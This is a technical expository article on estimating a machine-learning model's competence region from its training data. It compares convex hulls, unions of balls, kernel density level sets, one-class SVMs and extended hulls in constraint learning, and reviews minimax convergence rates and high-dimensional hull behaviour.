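# Can the region where a learned model is competent be estimated from its training data?

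## The question and the terms it needs

A machine-learning model is a function that a training procedure fits to examples. Each example usually pairs an input, such as a photograph or a set of sensor readings, with a recorded answer. After training, the model returns an answer for any input in the right format, including inputs that resemble none of the examples. Some of these answers are wrong, and the output does not always show which.

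Anyone who has a trained model and its training set needs to know on which inputs they can rely on the model. *Comparative Evaluation of Applicability Domain Definition Methods for Regression Models* (Khurshid, Loganathan and Duvinage, 2024) describes how this question arises in vaccine manufacturing at the drug company GSK. Sensors in the fermenters record dissolved oxygen, pressure and temperature, and a model uses these readings to predict how much vaccine a batch will yield. The model is trained on past batches, but raw materials and equipment change afterwards, and an overestimate of the yield can lead to a shortage. Nobody can compute the error when the prediction arrives, because the true yield is not yet known.

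One proposal is to estimate the region that the training inputs occupy, trust the model inside it, and refuse every other input or hand it to a person or a backup system. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) develop a version of this proposal in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, with aviation as their test case. They use collected data to derive a system's operational design domain, which is the set of operating conditions its makers declare it is designed for. Their method centres a bell-shaped function on each recorded condition, combines these functions into a score between 0 and 1, and counts a new condition as inside the domain when its score reaches a threshold.

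In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) dispute a belief that they think underlies much work of this kind, namely that what a model knows is equivalent to the information in its training set. To examine that belief, we have to distinguish several regions that are all loosely called a model's "domain".

### The regions

The training distribution is the probability distribution from which the training inputs come, and the training set is a finite sample from it. The distribution's density at a point is roughly the probability of a small neighbourhood divided by the neighbourhood's volume. Its support is the smallest closed set that contains all the probability. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) gives an equivalent definition, under which a point belongs to the support if every ball around it, however small,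 has positive probability. This condition is weak enough that a point can lie in the support even if no example in a training set of a million fell anywhere near it.

For this reason many methods aim at a density level set, the set of inputs where the training density exceeds a chosen level. Rigollet and Vert (2009), in *Optimal rates for plug-in estimators of density level sets*, note that level zero gives back the support and that a higher level marks more observations as abnormal. Level sets have the drawback that, unlike the support, they depend on how one measures volume. Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, stress that the choice of this reference measure helps determine what counts as an anomaly. For example, if squares have side lengths uniform between 0 and 1, the density in terms of side length is 1 throughout, so a level of 0.9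 keeps every square. If someone records areas instead, the density is high for small areas and low for large ones, and the same level excludes every square with a side above about 0.56, which is 44% of the data.

Unlike the above, the competence region depends on the model. It is the set of inputs on which a given model's error is within a stated tolerance. If f(x) is the model's answer, t(x) the true one and τ the tolerance, the region contains every x for which |f(x) − t(x)| ≤ τ. Where one input can have several true answers, as when two patients with the same readings have different outcomes, an average error replaces this difference. Guérin and colleagues use the term "model scope" for the strict version, in which the model's answer must equal the true one.

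The competence region depends on the model, the true answers and the tolerance as well as the inputs, so it can change even when the support, which depends only on the inputs, does not. As Guérin and colleagues point out, a second network with different weights will probably have a different scope, even if both networks learned from the same data. The tolerance depends on the intended use. According to *Statistical Validation of Computer Models* (2026), whether a discrepancy matters depends on its size and on "the accuracy that the application requires". In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) call the definition of model scope purely theoretical, because applying it would require knowing the true answer for every possible input.

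People do have a validated region, the set of inputs for which tests have given evidence about the model's behaviour. This region can be far from the inputs for which they need the model. *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (Jakeman, Barba and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model of the Humboldt Glacier in Greenland. Its makers can validate it on how fast the grounding line, where the ice begins to float, moved over the last decade, but they want it to forecast the glacier's mass in 2100.

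The accepted region is the set of inputs on which a boundary lets the model act. Unlike the competence region, it is chosen by a designer. *Finding Competence Regions in Domain Generalization* (Müller, Radev and colleagues, 2023) uses "competence region" differently, to mean the inputs on which a warning score stays below a threshold. In the terms above, that is an accepted region, and the model may or may not be right there.

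The deployment distribution is the distribution of inputs the model receives in use. It may differ from the training distribution. An input drawn from any distribution other than the training distribution is out-of-distribution, though it can still lie inside the support. Statisticians use the term covariate shift when the frequency of inputs changes but the correct answer for each input does not. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that has to work at night.

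Engineers already distinguish between some of these regions. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) gives two separate reasons for narrowing the conditions in which the estimator may operate: too little data in some areas of the input space, and poor model behaviour in some areas. The proposal to trust a model wherever it has training data addresses only the shortage of data.

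### A one-dimensional example

Suppose each input is a single number x, and the training inputs are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1. The true answer is y = x up to x = 2, except between 0.40 and 0.45, where it is x + 1. Beyond 2 it is 0. With enough data, fitting a straight line by least absolute error gives exactly y = x, and we use that line as the model. Least squares would tilt and shift it a little. The error tolerance is 0.1.

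The support is [0, 1]. The competence region consists of [0, 0.40] and [0.45, 2]. It has a gap inside the support, and it extends one unit beyond the support because the pattern the line has captured happens to continue there.

Now suppose the deployment inputs are uniform on [0, 2] and the model's support boundary is estimated without error, so it accepts exactly the inputs in [0, 1].

| Inputs | Model's answer | Boundary | Result | Share of deployment inputs |
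|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.40 | right | accepts | correct acceptance | 20% |
| 0.40 to 0.45 | wrong | accepts | false acceptance | 2.5% |
| 0.45 to 1 | right | accepts | correct acceptance | 27.5% |
| 1 to 2 | right | refuses | false refusal | 50% |

A false acceptance lets the model act on an input it gets wrong, and a false refusal stops it on an input it would have got right. In aviation and other safety-critical work the two mistakes have different consequences, and Dario and colleagues measure them separately, as "residual hazard" and "availability cost".

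The boundary here excludes half of all inputs, and the model would have answered all of those correctly. It is wrong on 5% of the inputs that remain. Without the boundary, its error rate would have been 2.5%, so the boundary has doubled the error rate by removing only correct answers. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the standard terms for these quantities. Coverage is the probability that an input falls in the accepted region, here 50%, and selective risk is the error rate within that region, here 5%. A boundary around the competence region would have had a coverage of 97.5% and a selective risk of zero.

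Small changes to the example alter the conclusion. If the deployment inputs are uniform on [0, 4], the unguarded line is wrong on just over half of them, and the same support boundary removes nearly all of those errors. The boundary still rejects the quarter of inputs between 1 and 2 for no benefit, but most users would want to use it.

How well the support indicates competence also depends on the model. A nearest-neighbour rule trained on the same inputs as the line returns the recorded answer of the closest training input. With plenty of data, it follows the jump between 0.40 and 0.45 almost perfectly. Beyond 1 it keeps returning an answer close to 1, which is within tolerance only up to 1.1. Its competence region is therefore roughly [0, 1.1]. For deployment on [0, 2], the support boundary makes almost no false acceptances and wrongly refuses only 5% of inputs, so it is a good guide to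 this rule's competence, although it was a poor guide to the line's.

If the true answer dropped to 0 at x = 1 instead of at x = 2, the training set and the fitted line would be the same, but all the refusals would be correct. Nothing in the data distinguishes the two cases, so a method that accepts inputs beyond 1 has to assume something about how the pattern continues.

The hole inside the support is different because tests can find it, though they can also miss it. If a tester draws 20 fresh inputs from the training distribution, the chance that none falls between 0.40 and 0.45 is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%, and the tester would then report perfect accuracy. With 100 inputs, the chance falls below 1%. Hodge and colleagues describe a similar fault in practice, a traffic-sign detector that has failed to learn a particular sign because of how its makers tuned the training. Collecting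 more inputs of the kind already in the training set does not by itself fix a fault in the model.

### Error as volume and error as probability

The example assumed a perfect boundary. A real one is estimated from a finite sample and is somewhat wrong. Two common measures of this error use the symmetric difference between the estimated region and the true one, which is the set of points that belong to exactly one of them. The first is the volume of this set (length in one dimension, area in two), and the second is the probability that a random input lands in it. Patschkowski and Rohde (2016), in *Adaptation to lowest density regions with application to support recovery*, judge estimates of the support by volume. Schölkopf, Williamson and colleagues (1999), in *Support Vector Method for Novelty Detection*, instead look for a simple region such that a new input from the training distribution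 falls outside it with a probability fixed in advance.

The two measures can disagree widely. Suppose that 99% of the training inputs lie evenly between 0 and 0.5, and the remaining 1% evenly between 0.5 and 1. An estimate that stops at 0.5 misses half of the support by length but only 1% by training probability. The disagreement is worse when an estimate extends beyond the support, because no training inputs fall there and the excess adds no error in training probability. Even an estimate covering the entire number line would have zero error by that measure. A method that controls training probability therefore needs another requirement to keep the region small, such as the simplicity that Schölkopf and colleagues ask for.

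Probability has the advantage that people can check it by drawing fresh inputs and counting how many the boundary refuses. For volume, Steinwart and colleagues knew of no way to estimate the error of a density level set from test inputs with guaranteed accuracy, and they strongly doubted that one could exist.

When the density has a known upper bound, the probability error is at most that bound times the volume error. A small probability error does not guarantee a small volume error where the density comes close to zero, as it often does near the edge of the support.

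Users care about probability under the deployment distribution. If deployment inputs are uniform on [0, 2], the stretch from 0.5 to 1 holds 25% of them, though it held only 1% of the training inputs. In general, if the deployment density is at most k times the training density everywhere, an error measured in training probability grows by a factor of at most k when measured in deployment probability. In this example, k is 25 between 0.5 and 1. Beyond x = 1 the training density is zero, so no finite k exists, and a small error in training probability does not guarantee a small error in deployment.

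### The kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence can help determine whether a boundary around the training data can stand in for the competence region. Theorems can rule out every method of a given type, but only under stated assumptions about the density and the shape of the region. Experiments on classifiers with known answers can count false acceptances and false refusals directly for the models and datasets tested. Chemistry, mapping and aviation use their own boundaries in practice, and experience there can show which definitions people are able to apply and how well those definitions predict error. With language models, researchers can test whether having related text in the training data predicts a correct answer. Tests of the model itself can find failures wherever they occur, but they require true answers for the test inputs. For agents, which take actions as well as giving answers,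 trials can measure how much harm a boundary prevents and how much useful work it blocks.

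## How a boundary is drawn around training data

Methods for drawing a boundary differ in what they assume about the region's shape and in what the user must choose. Six training inputs with two variables each illustrate this: (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 0), (0, 1), (0, 2) and (3, 3). The first five form an L, and (3, 3) lies apart. There are also three new inputs: A (1, −0.3) is just below the foot of the L, B (1.5, 1.5) is in the empty space between the L and the isolated point, and C (2.8, 2.8) is close to the isolated point.

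### Boxes, hulls and balls

A bounding box accepts an input if each variable lies between its smallest and largest values in the training set. It has no tuning parameter. For the six points, the box is the square from 0 to 3 in both variables, so it accepts B and C and rejects A. The box does not account for relationships between variables. Even if temperature and pressure always rose together in the training data, it accepts the highest temperature with the lowest pressure.

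The convex hull takes such combinations into account. It is the set of all weighted averages w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ of the training inputs, where no weight is negative and the weights sum to 1. In two dimensions it is the shape inside a rubber band stretched around the points. The hull has no tuning parameter either. The idea of trusting a neural network only inside the hull goes back to work by Courrieu in 1994, according to Zhu and Burer (2025) in *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning*.

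The hull of the six points is a quadrilateral with corners (0, 0), (2, 0), (3, 3) and (0, 2). It includes B, although no training input lies within 1.5 units of B, and excludes A, which is only 0.3 units from a training input. A hull includes the empty regions between training points, and one outlying point can enlarge it greatly. Without (3, 3), this hull would shrink to a triangle that excludes both B and C. In a hundred or more dimensions, the hull usually excludes too much, since new inputs from the training distribution almost never fall inside it. One remedy is to enlarge the hull by a margin ε, which the user has to choose.

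When nothing is known about the shape of the support, Saavedra-Nieves (2014) points to an estimator that Chevalier proposed in 1976 and Devroye and Wise in 1980. It puts a ball of radius r around every training input and accepts whatever falls in at least one ball:

S = B(x₁, r) ∪ B(x₂, r) ∪ … ∪ B(xₙ, r).

This region can have holes and separate pieces. With r = 0.5, it contains A and C but not B. With r = 0.25, it contains none of the three inputs, and with r = 1.6 it contains all three.

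For the estimate to converge to the support, the radius has to shrink to zero as the sample grows, but not too quickly. A fixed radius leaves a margin of unsupported space around the edge however many points there are. If the radius shrinks faster than the gaps between neighbouring points, the region breaks into separate pieces and excludes most new inputs. A single radius that suits a dense area of the data can also leave holes in a sparse one.

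A related problem is finding which training inputs lie near the edge. Calder, Park and Slepčev (2021), in *Boundary Estimation from Point Clouds*, average the displacements from a point to all its neighbours within a radius r. Deep inside the region the displacements roughly cancel, while near an edge most neighbours lie on one side and the average points inward. To estimate the distance to the edge, the method then measures how far the neighbours extend in the opposite direction. Calder and colleagues also tried it on images of handwritten digits and clothing, although they had not designed it for such data. The images at the estimated boundary looked like outliers, and those deepest inside looked typical of their class. This does not establish whether a classifier gets the outlying images wrong.

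### Thresholds on an estimated density

The union of balls treats an input near one training point the same as an input near a thousand. A kernel density estimate counts the neighbours, giving nearby ones more weight:

p̂(x) = (1 / (n hᵈ)) × [K((x₁ − x)/h) + … + K((xₙ − x)/h)].

Here n is the number of training inputs and d the number of variables. The kernel K is usually bell-shaped, and the bandwidth h sets its width. The plug-in method accepts x when p̂(x) exceeds a chosen level λ. It is called "plug-in" because it replaces the true density in the definition of a level set with the estimated one. If K is 1 inside a ball of radius 1 and 0 outside it, and λ is zero, the plug-in method gives exactly the union of balls.

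The table shows the results of applying these estimators to A, B and C. The density columns use a Gaussian kernel and the level λ = 0.03, and give the estimated density in brackets.

| Input | Distance to nearest training input | Convex hull | Balls, r = 0.25 | Balls, r = 0.5 | Balls, r = 1.6 | Density, h = 0.6 | Density, h = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (1, −0.3) | 0.30 | refuse | refuse | accept | accept | accept (0.099) | accept (0.064) |
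| B (1.5, 1.5) | 1.58 | accept | refuse | refuse | accept | refuse (0.009) | accept (0.036) |
| C (2.8, 2.8) | 0.28 | accept | refuse | accept | accept | accept (0.066) | refuse (0.026) |

Changing the bandwidth from 0.6 to 1 swaps which of B and C falls inside the boundary. With the narrow kernel, C scores well because it is close to one training input. The wide kernel reduces that input's contribution to C's score, while B's score includes small contributions from all six training inputs. Adjusting λ cannot undo the swap, because B scores lower than C with the narrow kernel and higher with the wide one.

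*Minimax Hausdorff estimation of density level sets* (Rodríguez-Casal and Saavedra-Nieves, 2019) describes the choice of bandwidth as a practical weakness of the plug-in method. The estimate depends heavily on the bandwidth, and most work on level sets has not studied in depth how to select it. The method can also fail where the density is flat. Rigollet and Vert give the example of a density that equals 1/2 on the whole interval from 0 to 1 and is lower elsewhere. The set where the density exceeds 1/2 is empty, but a density estimate that is too high by any amount accepts the entire interval. To address this, they raise the threshold by a small amount that shrinks as the sample grows.

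Rodríguez-Casal and Saavedra-Nieves combine a density estimate with an assumption about shape. Their r-convex hull is what remains after removing every open ball of radius r that contains no data. In their example, points are scattered over a ring whose hole has radius 0.2. Removing empty balls of radius 0.15 preserves the hole, but balls of radius 0.25 don't fit inside it, so the hull covers it. To choose r from the data, they use a density estimate to identify training inputs clearly above the density level and those clearly below it. They find the largest r at which the hull of the dense points contains none of the sparse ones, then use a somewhat smaller radius. The method still needs a bandwidth for the density estimate, and computation limits where people can use r-convex hulls. In *Rate of convergence for geometric inference based on the empirical Christoffel function*, Vu, Bachoc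 and Pauwels (2020) say they know of an efficient test for whether a point belongs to such a hull only in two dimensions.

### Choosing the region directly

A method can also search for a region directly, without first estimating the density. One such region is the minimum-volume set, the smallest region that contains a given share of the probability, such as 95%. It is typically a density level set, because taking the densest places first collects that share in the least volume.

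Excess mass turns this idea into a score. For a candidate region G and a level λ, it is

H(G) = P(G) − λ × volume(G),

where P(G) is the probability that a training input falls in G. Adding a small piece to G raises the score exactly when the density there exceeds λ, so the level set has the highest score of all regions. In practice the user replaces P(G) by the fraction of training inputs in G and searches within a limited family of shapes, such as convex sets or ellipses. Without that limit, a region consisting of the training points alone would win, with a fraction of 1 and a volume of zero.

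The full hull of the six points has area 6 and contains all of them, while the triangle that leaves out (3, 3) has area 2 and contains five. Their scores are 1 − 6λ and 5/6 − 2λ. At λ = 0.03 the hull scores higher, 0.82 to 0.77, and at λ = 0.08 the triangle does, 0.67 to 0.52. The scores are equal at λ = 1/24, and below that value including the isolated point raises the score despite adding 4 units of area. The family of shapes also matters, because both of these regions exclude A, and any convex region that contained the whole L and C would also contain B.

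Excess mass has a practical advantage over the volume of the symmetric difference, which Steinwart and colleagues doubted anyone could estimate from test inputs. Anyone who can compute a region's volume can estimate its excess mass by counting how many fresh inputs fall inside. Steinwart and colleagues also show that maximising it amounts to ordinary classification. One labels the training inputs +1, draws artificial inputs from a reference distribution and labels them −1, and then trains a classifier to separate the two groups. If the training inputs have total weight s and the artificial ones 1 − s, the probability of the label +1 at x is

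s p(x) / (s p(x) + 1 − s),

where p is the density relative to the reference distribution. This exceeds one half exactly when p(x) > (1 − s)/s, so setting s = 1/(1 + λ) places the classifier's boundary at level λ. The artificial inputs are not examples of the model failing. They only tell the classifier how to measure volume.

The one-class support vector machine needs no artificial inputs. Schölkopf et al. (2001), in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, look for a function that is positive on the region and negative outside it. The method represents each input x by a vector Φ(x), usually in a space of very high dimension, such that the inner product of two vectors equals a kernel k(x, x′). In that space it looks for a flat boundary that separates most of the training inputs from the origin, as far from the origin as possible. It does this by minimising

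½|w|² − ρ + (1/(νn)) × (ξ₁ + … + ξₙ), subject to w·Φ(xᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

The vector w sets the boundary's direction, ρ sets its offset, and ξᵢ measures how far training input i falls on the wrong side. The solution accepts x when α₁k(x₁, x) + … + αₙk(xₙ, x) ≥ ρ. The weights αᵢ sum to 1, and none exceeds 1/(νn). Many of the weights are usually zero, and the training inputs with non-zero weights are called support vectors.

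The parameter ν, between 0 and 1, limits how many training inputs the boundary can leave outside. Each input outside has the maximum weight 1/(νn), and the weights sum to 1, so at most a fraction ν of the inputs can be outside. The same two constraints mean that at least a fraction ν must be support vectors. With six points and ν = 1/3, at most two lie outside and at least two are support vectors. At ν = 1 every weight equals 1/6, and the left side of the acceptance rule is a kernel density estimate up to a constant factor.

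The user still has to choose the kernel's width. A very narrow kernel can produce a boundary that encloses at least 95% of the training inputs, as ν = 0.05 requires, but excludes almost every new input, because the enclosed region is only a small area around each training point.

### The threshold and the distance

Every method that can leave out part of the data requires a number such as λ or ν, which the training inputs do not determine. Rigollet and Vert call the choice of λ critical and place it outside the scope of their work. Steinwart and colleagues note that anomaly detection applications typically provide only unlabelled samples, so people have to assume in advance what counts as an anomaly. In the six-point example, the isolated point could be a recording error or the only sample from an important operating condition, and its coordinates would be the same in both cases.

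Choosing a probability is often easier than choosing a density, because the numerical value of a density means little to most users. Rodríguez-Casal and Saavedra-Nieves define a level set by the largest density threshold at which the set still contains a probability of at least 1 − τ. They illustrate this with the home locations of 322 people diagnosed with leukaemia in north-west England. The set is a legitimate summary of the data both at τ = 0.05, where it covers nearly all of the area where cases occurred, and at τ = 0.95, where it covers only the area around the main concentration.

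Choosing τ = 0.05 means refusing 5% of inputs from the training distribution, whatever the model's error rate. If the model is right on all those inputs, every refusal is a false refusal. If it is wrong on 30% of them, even a boundary that refused only errors would leave an error rate of 25/95, or about 26%, among the accepted inputs. Finding a threshold that balances false acceptances against false refusals requires true answers for at least some inputs, and some materials scientists set density thresholds from a model's measured errors.

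Most of these methods also depend on how one measures distance. Recording the second variable of the six points in units ten times smaller makes its values ten times larger. Input A is then 3 units from its nearest training input, and a ball of radius 0.5 no longer accepts it. The convex hull still accepts the same inputs. Vu and colleagues study another estimator that is unaffected by such rescaling. For a query point z, it takes all polynomials up to a chosen degree that equal 1 at z and finds the smallest mean square any of them has on the training inputs. When z is far from the data, one of these polynomials can stay near zero on the data, so a small minimum is a reason to reject z. The user has to choose the degree and the threshold for rejection.

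Distances between raw pixel values are often a poor measure of how similar two photographs are. Shifting a photograph by one pixel can change most of its pixel values without changing what it depicts. Many methods therefore compute distances between learned features, the numbers that an inner layer of a neural network produces for an input. Training shapes these features for the task, so two photographs of the same object can have similar features even when their pixels differ.

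A boundary in feature space cannot separate inputs that differ only in ways the network ignores. Suppose a network trained on the six points learns to use only the first variable. The input (1, 50) then has the same feature as the training input (1, 0), so a ball of any radius around that feature accepts it. A density estimate or a one-class support vector machine fitted to the features cannot tell the two inputs apart either. If the second variable does not affect the right answer, accepting (1, 50) is correct, and a boundary on the raw inputs would have caused a false refusal. If the second variable does matter, the network still returns the same answer for both inputs, because its later layers receive the same feature, and the boundary accepts (1, 50) even though the answer is wrong.

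### When an optimiser chooses the inputs

In constraint learning, a solver chooses the model's new inputs, whereas in the cases so far they came from outside. A company might train a model to predict demand from price, put the model into a formula for profit, and have a solver find the most profitable price. Suppose the model is exact at 999 of 1,000 possible prices and greatly overestimates demand at the other one. Its average error is tiny, but the solver will probably pick the price with the error, because the predicted profit is highest there. The deployment distribution is then concentrated on a price that the solver chose partly because the model was wrong about it.

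Zhu and Burer show the effect with a model that the software company Gurobi built to set avocado prices in eight regions of the United States. The average price in the data was $1.14. With prices capped at $2.00, the solver chose the cap in seven regions, and the model predicted a profit of $45.84 million for one off-peak week, although average revenue in such weeks had been $31.10 million. Restricting prices to the bounding box of past prices reduced the predicted profit to $39.51 million, and restricting them to the convex hull reduced it to $38.02 million. Nobody knows the true profit at any of these prices, so the example doesn't show which prediction was most accurate.

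A boundary used in this way must also take a form that a solver can handle. Boxes and hulls need only linear constraints. Vu and colleagues say that a union of balls may be harder to optimise over, and they see their own method's boundary, the level set of a polynomial, as an advantage.

The ordinary hull keeps the solver away from errors far from the training data, but the solver can still choose inputs inside the hull where the model is wrong. Zhu and Burer therefore take the hull over inputs and outputs together. Each training point becomes a vector of the input, the recorded output and the objective value. The basic version includes only points that satisfy the problem's constraints. The solver may choose an input only if the input, the model's prediction and the resulting objective value form a vector inside this hull. The idea comes from the true problem, where minimising over such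 a hull would give the true optimum, because a weighted average of objective values cannot be lower than the smallest of them.

In their one-dimensional example, the function to be minimised is (x − 1.75)², and the training inputs are 1.00, 1.75, 2.25 and 3.00. The least-squares line fitted to the four recorded values is 0.5x − 0.406. Within the ordinary hull, from 1 to 3, the line is lowest at x = 1, where it predicts 0.09 and the true value is 0.56. The extended hull excludes this solution because the prediction lies below every weighted average of recorded points at x = 1. The solution moves to x = 1.375, where the line predicts 0.28 and the true value is 0.14. The prediction is more accurate there and the input is closer to the true optimum at 1.75, but the predicted minimum is further from the true minimum of 0.

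Zhu and Burer then ran 37,800 experiments on seven standard test functions with 2 to 10 variables, using random forests, gradient-boosted trees and small neural networks. In over 60% of them, the extended hull gave a smaller prediction error at the chosen input than the ordinary hull did, though the most common single outcome was a tie. The extended hull reduced the error by a factor of up to 1,000 in the best cases, and in the worst cases its error was usually no more than 100 times that of the ordinary hull.

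A separate pricing test used two products with known demand functions and a cap on total demand. The table shows median errors for that test and for two of the seven functions with uniformly sampled inputs. Each error is a multiple of the bounding box's error.

| Test | Error measured | Ordinary hull | Extended hull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powell function | prediction at the chosen input | 0.99 | 0.09 |
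| Peaks function | prediction at the chosen input | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Pricing | prediction at the chosen prices | 0.99 | 0.16 |
| Pricing | violation of the demand cap | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| Pricing | gap between predicted and true best revenue | 1.06 | 10.81 |

In the pricing test, the extended hull made the predictions much more reliable but kept the solver away from the best prices. Zhu and Burer consider this a worthwhile trade-off overall, since a plan that breaks a real constraint cannot be truly optimal. They also say they lack practical guidelines for choosing a boundary in a given case. Enlarging the extended hull by the smaller of the two margins they tried brought nearly all the errors in the pricing test back to those of the bounding box.

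The extended hull is built from recorded answers as well as inputs, so it can exclude a prediction even where training inputs are plentiful. It still misses some errors there. In the earlier example, the straight line is wrong between 0.40 and 0.45, and at 0.42 it predicts 0.42. The point (0.42, 0.42) lies on the segment between the recorded points near (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the extended hull contains it and the error goes undetected.

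## Theory: what can be learned from the training inputs alone

Six points are enough to show how estimators differ, but not how much they improve with more data. Statisticians describe this improvement by the minimax rate. They fix a class of possible densities and find, for each estimator, the density on which its average error is largest. The minimax rate is the speed at which this worst-case error falls with the sample size for the best possible estimator. No method that uses only the training inputs can achieve a faster rate over the whole class. Patschkowski and Rohde note that many people consider this standard pessimistic, since the density in a given application may be much easier to estimate than the worst one in its class.

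### Rates for level sets and supports

The rates depend on four quantities, including the sample size n, the number of variables d, and the smoothness β, which describes how gradually the density changes. At β = 1, the difference in density between two points is at most a constant times the distance between them. Values below 1 allow steeper changes over short distances, and values above 1 mean that a polynomial closely approximates the density around each point.

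The margin exponent γ describes how quickly the density moves away from the level λ. The inputs whose density is within ε of λ, but not exactly λ, must have a total volume of at most a constant times ε^γ. If the density crosses the level at a steady slope, halving ε halves this volume, so γ = 1. If the density flattens out near the level, γ is smaller, and a slight error in the estimated density puts a large volume of inputs on the wrong side of the level.

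For level sets, Rigollet and Vert prove that the best estimator's worst-case errors are, up to constant factors,

volume error: (n / log n)^(−γβ/(2β+d)),

excess-mass error: n^(−(1+γ)β/(2β+d)).

The excess-mass error is how far the estimated region's excess mass falls below that of the true level set. It weights each misplaced point by the difference between its density and λ, so misplacing points whose density is near λ adds little to the error.

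The plug-in method reaches both rates. A kernel of width h blurs the density, which causes an error of about h^β. It also averages over roughly nh^d inputs, which leaves a random error of about 1/√(nh^d). Widening the kernel increases the first error and reduces the second. They are equal at h = n^(−1/(2β+d)), where each is n^(−β/(2β+d)). A density error of this size can misplace only points whose density is that close to λ, and by the definition of γ these points occupy a volume of at most about the error raised to the power γ. Each misplaced point adds at most the density error to the excess-mass error, which raises the power to 1 + γ. Ignoring logarithms, these are the rates above.

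For the support, γ describes the volume of the region where the density is positive but below ε. Patschkowski and Rohde show that the volume error falls as n^(−γβ/(β+d)), up to logarithmic factors. They prove that an estimator reaches this rate for β up to 2, and leave open whether any estimator does for smoother densities.

The table shows how many times larger the sample must be to halve each error in different dimensions, with β = γ = 1 and the logarithms ignored.

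| Error | Rate | d = 2 | d = 10 | d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level set, volume | n^(−1/(d+2)) | 16 | 4,096 | 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Level set, excess mass | n^(−2/(d+2)) | 4 | 64 | 2 × 10¹⁵ |
| Support, volume | n^(−1/(d+1)) | 8 | 2,048 | 3 × 10³⁰ |

With ten variables, someone with 1,000 inputs would need about four million to halve the volume error of a level set and 64,000 to halve the excess-mass error. With a hundred variables, neither improvement is feasible.

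A very smooth density makes level sets easier to estimate. If γ = 1 and β equals the number of variables, Rigollet and Vert's upper bound becomes n^(−1/3), again without the logarithm, and eight times the data halves the volume error in any dimension. But the user must assume that the density has roughly as many well-behaved derivatives as there are variables. Smoothness doesn't help in the same way when estimating the support. A smooth density fades out gradually at the edge of its support, leaving few inputs there, and Patschkowski and Rohde show that for a density with bounded support the product γβ cannot exceed 1. The exponent is then at most 1/(β+d), so halving the error takes more than 2^d times as many inputs.

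Volume error is a total over the whole boundary, so a region with a tiny volume error can still have a thin spike that reaches far from the true set. *Adaptive Hausdorff Estimation of Density Level Sets* (Singh, Scott and Nowak, 2009) instead studies the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from any point of one region to the nearest point of the other. If the density moves away from the level in proportion to the distance from the boundary, the rate is (n / log n)^(−1/(d+2)), which gives the same factors as the table's first row. Singh and colleagues also have to exclude level sets with arbitrarily thin ribbons or arbitrarily small isolated pieces, because a finite sample cannot reveal them.

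### Why no estimator does better

To prove the lower bounds, Rigollet and Vert construct densities that have different level sets but produce nearly indistinguishable samples. They start with a density that equals the level λ = 1 everywhere on a cube with sides of length 1, and divide the cube into small cells of width κ. In some cells they add a bump of height about κ^β, roughly the tallest the smoothness condition allows. They dig equal hollows in other cells to keep the total probability at 1. Cells with bumps contribute to the level set, unlike those with hollows.

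A cell contains about nκ^d training inputs, and this count varies randomly by about √(nκ^d). A bump changes the expected count by about nκ^(β+d). This change is no larger than the random variation when nκ^(2β+d) is at most about 1, so bumps of width κ = n^(−1/(2β+d)) can't be reliably detected. Any estimator has to guess which cells contain them, and for some arrangement of bumps it gets a substantial share of the cells wrong. The margin condition limits the total volume of the affected cells to about κ^(γβ), because the density in them is within κ^β of the level. Substituting the width κ gives the volume rate without its logarithm, and a refinement of the argument adds the logarithm. Multiplying by the height of the bumps gives the excess-mass rate.

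With a million inputs and β = 1, the width n^(−1/(d+2)) is 0.03 for two variables, 0.32 for ten and 0.87 for a hundred. Constant factors change these numbers, but with a hundred variables a hidden bump can be nearly as wide as the cube.

The support is easier to estimate because bumps are easier to detect where the density would otherwise be zero. Suppose a cell well inside the data should contain 10,000 inputs, give or take 100. A bump that adds 50 more goes unnoticed. If the cell should be empty, the same bump is obvious, since even one input shows that the cell belongs to the support. Near the edge, a bump therefore goes undetected only while nκ^(β+d) is at most about 1, which replaces 2β + d by β + d in the rate. Patschkowski and Rohde give the same explanation in terms of the Hellinger distance, which measures how easily two distributions can be distinguished from samples. The square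 of this distance grows with the square of the bump's height at a positive level, but with the height itself at level zero.

### How often new inputs fall inside the convex hull

In high dimensions, almost all new points can fall outside the convex hull of the training inputs, even when they come from the same distribution. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) examines this problem in detail and cites a theorem by Bárány and Füredi about points drawn uniformly from a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, the probability that a new point falls inside the hull of N earlier points tends to 1 if N exceeds 2^(d/2)/d, and to 0 if N is below it. As a rough guide, this threshold is about 670,000 points for 50 variables and 11 trillion for 100.

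Balestriero and colleagues then tested real images. They used ResNet-18, an image network trained on the photograph collection ImageNet, to represent each image by 512 features. They picked 10, 20 or 30 of these features at random and counted how many test images fell inside the hull of the training images.

| Images | Training images | Inside, 10 features | Inside, 20 features | Inside, 30 features |
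|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 50,000 | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR, small photographs | 50,000 | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet, photographs | 1 million | 90% | 26% | 1% |

The test images in these results come from the same sources as the training images, and networks classify such images well even when they lie outside the hull. A new point lies outside the hull when it is more extreme than every training point in at least one direction. High-dimensional spaces have so many directions that this happens to almost every new point, even one very close to a training point. A rule that rejected every input outside the hull would therefore reject nearly every new input, including many that the network would classify correctly.

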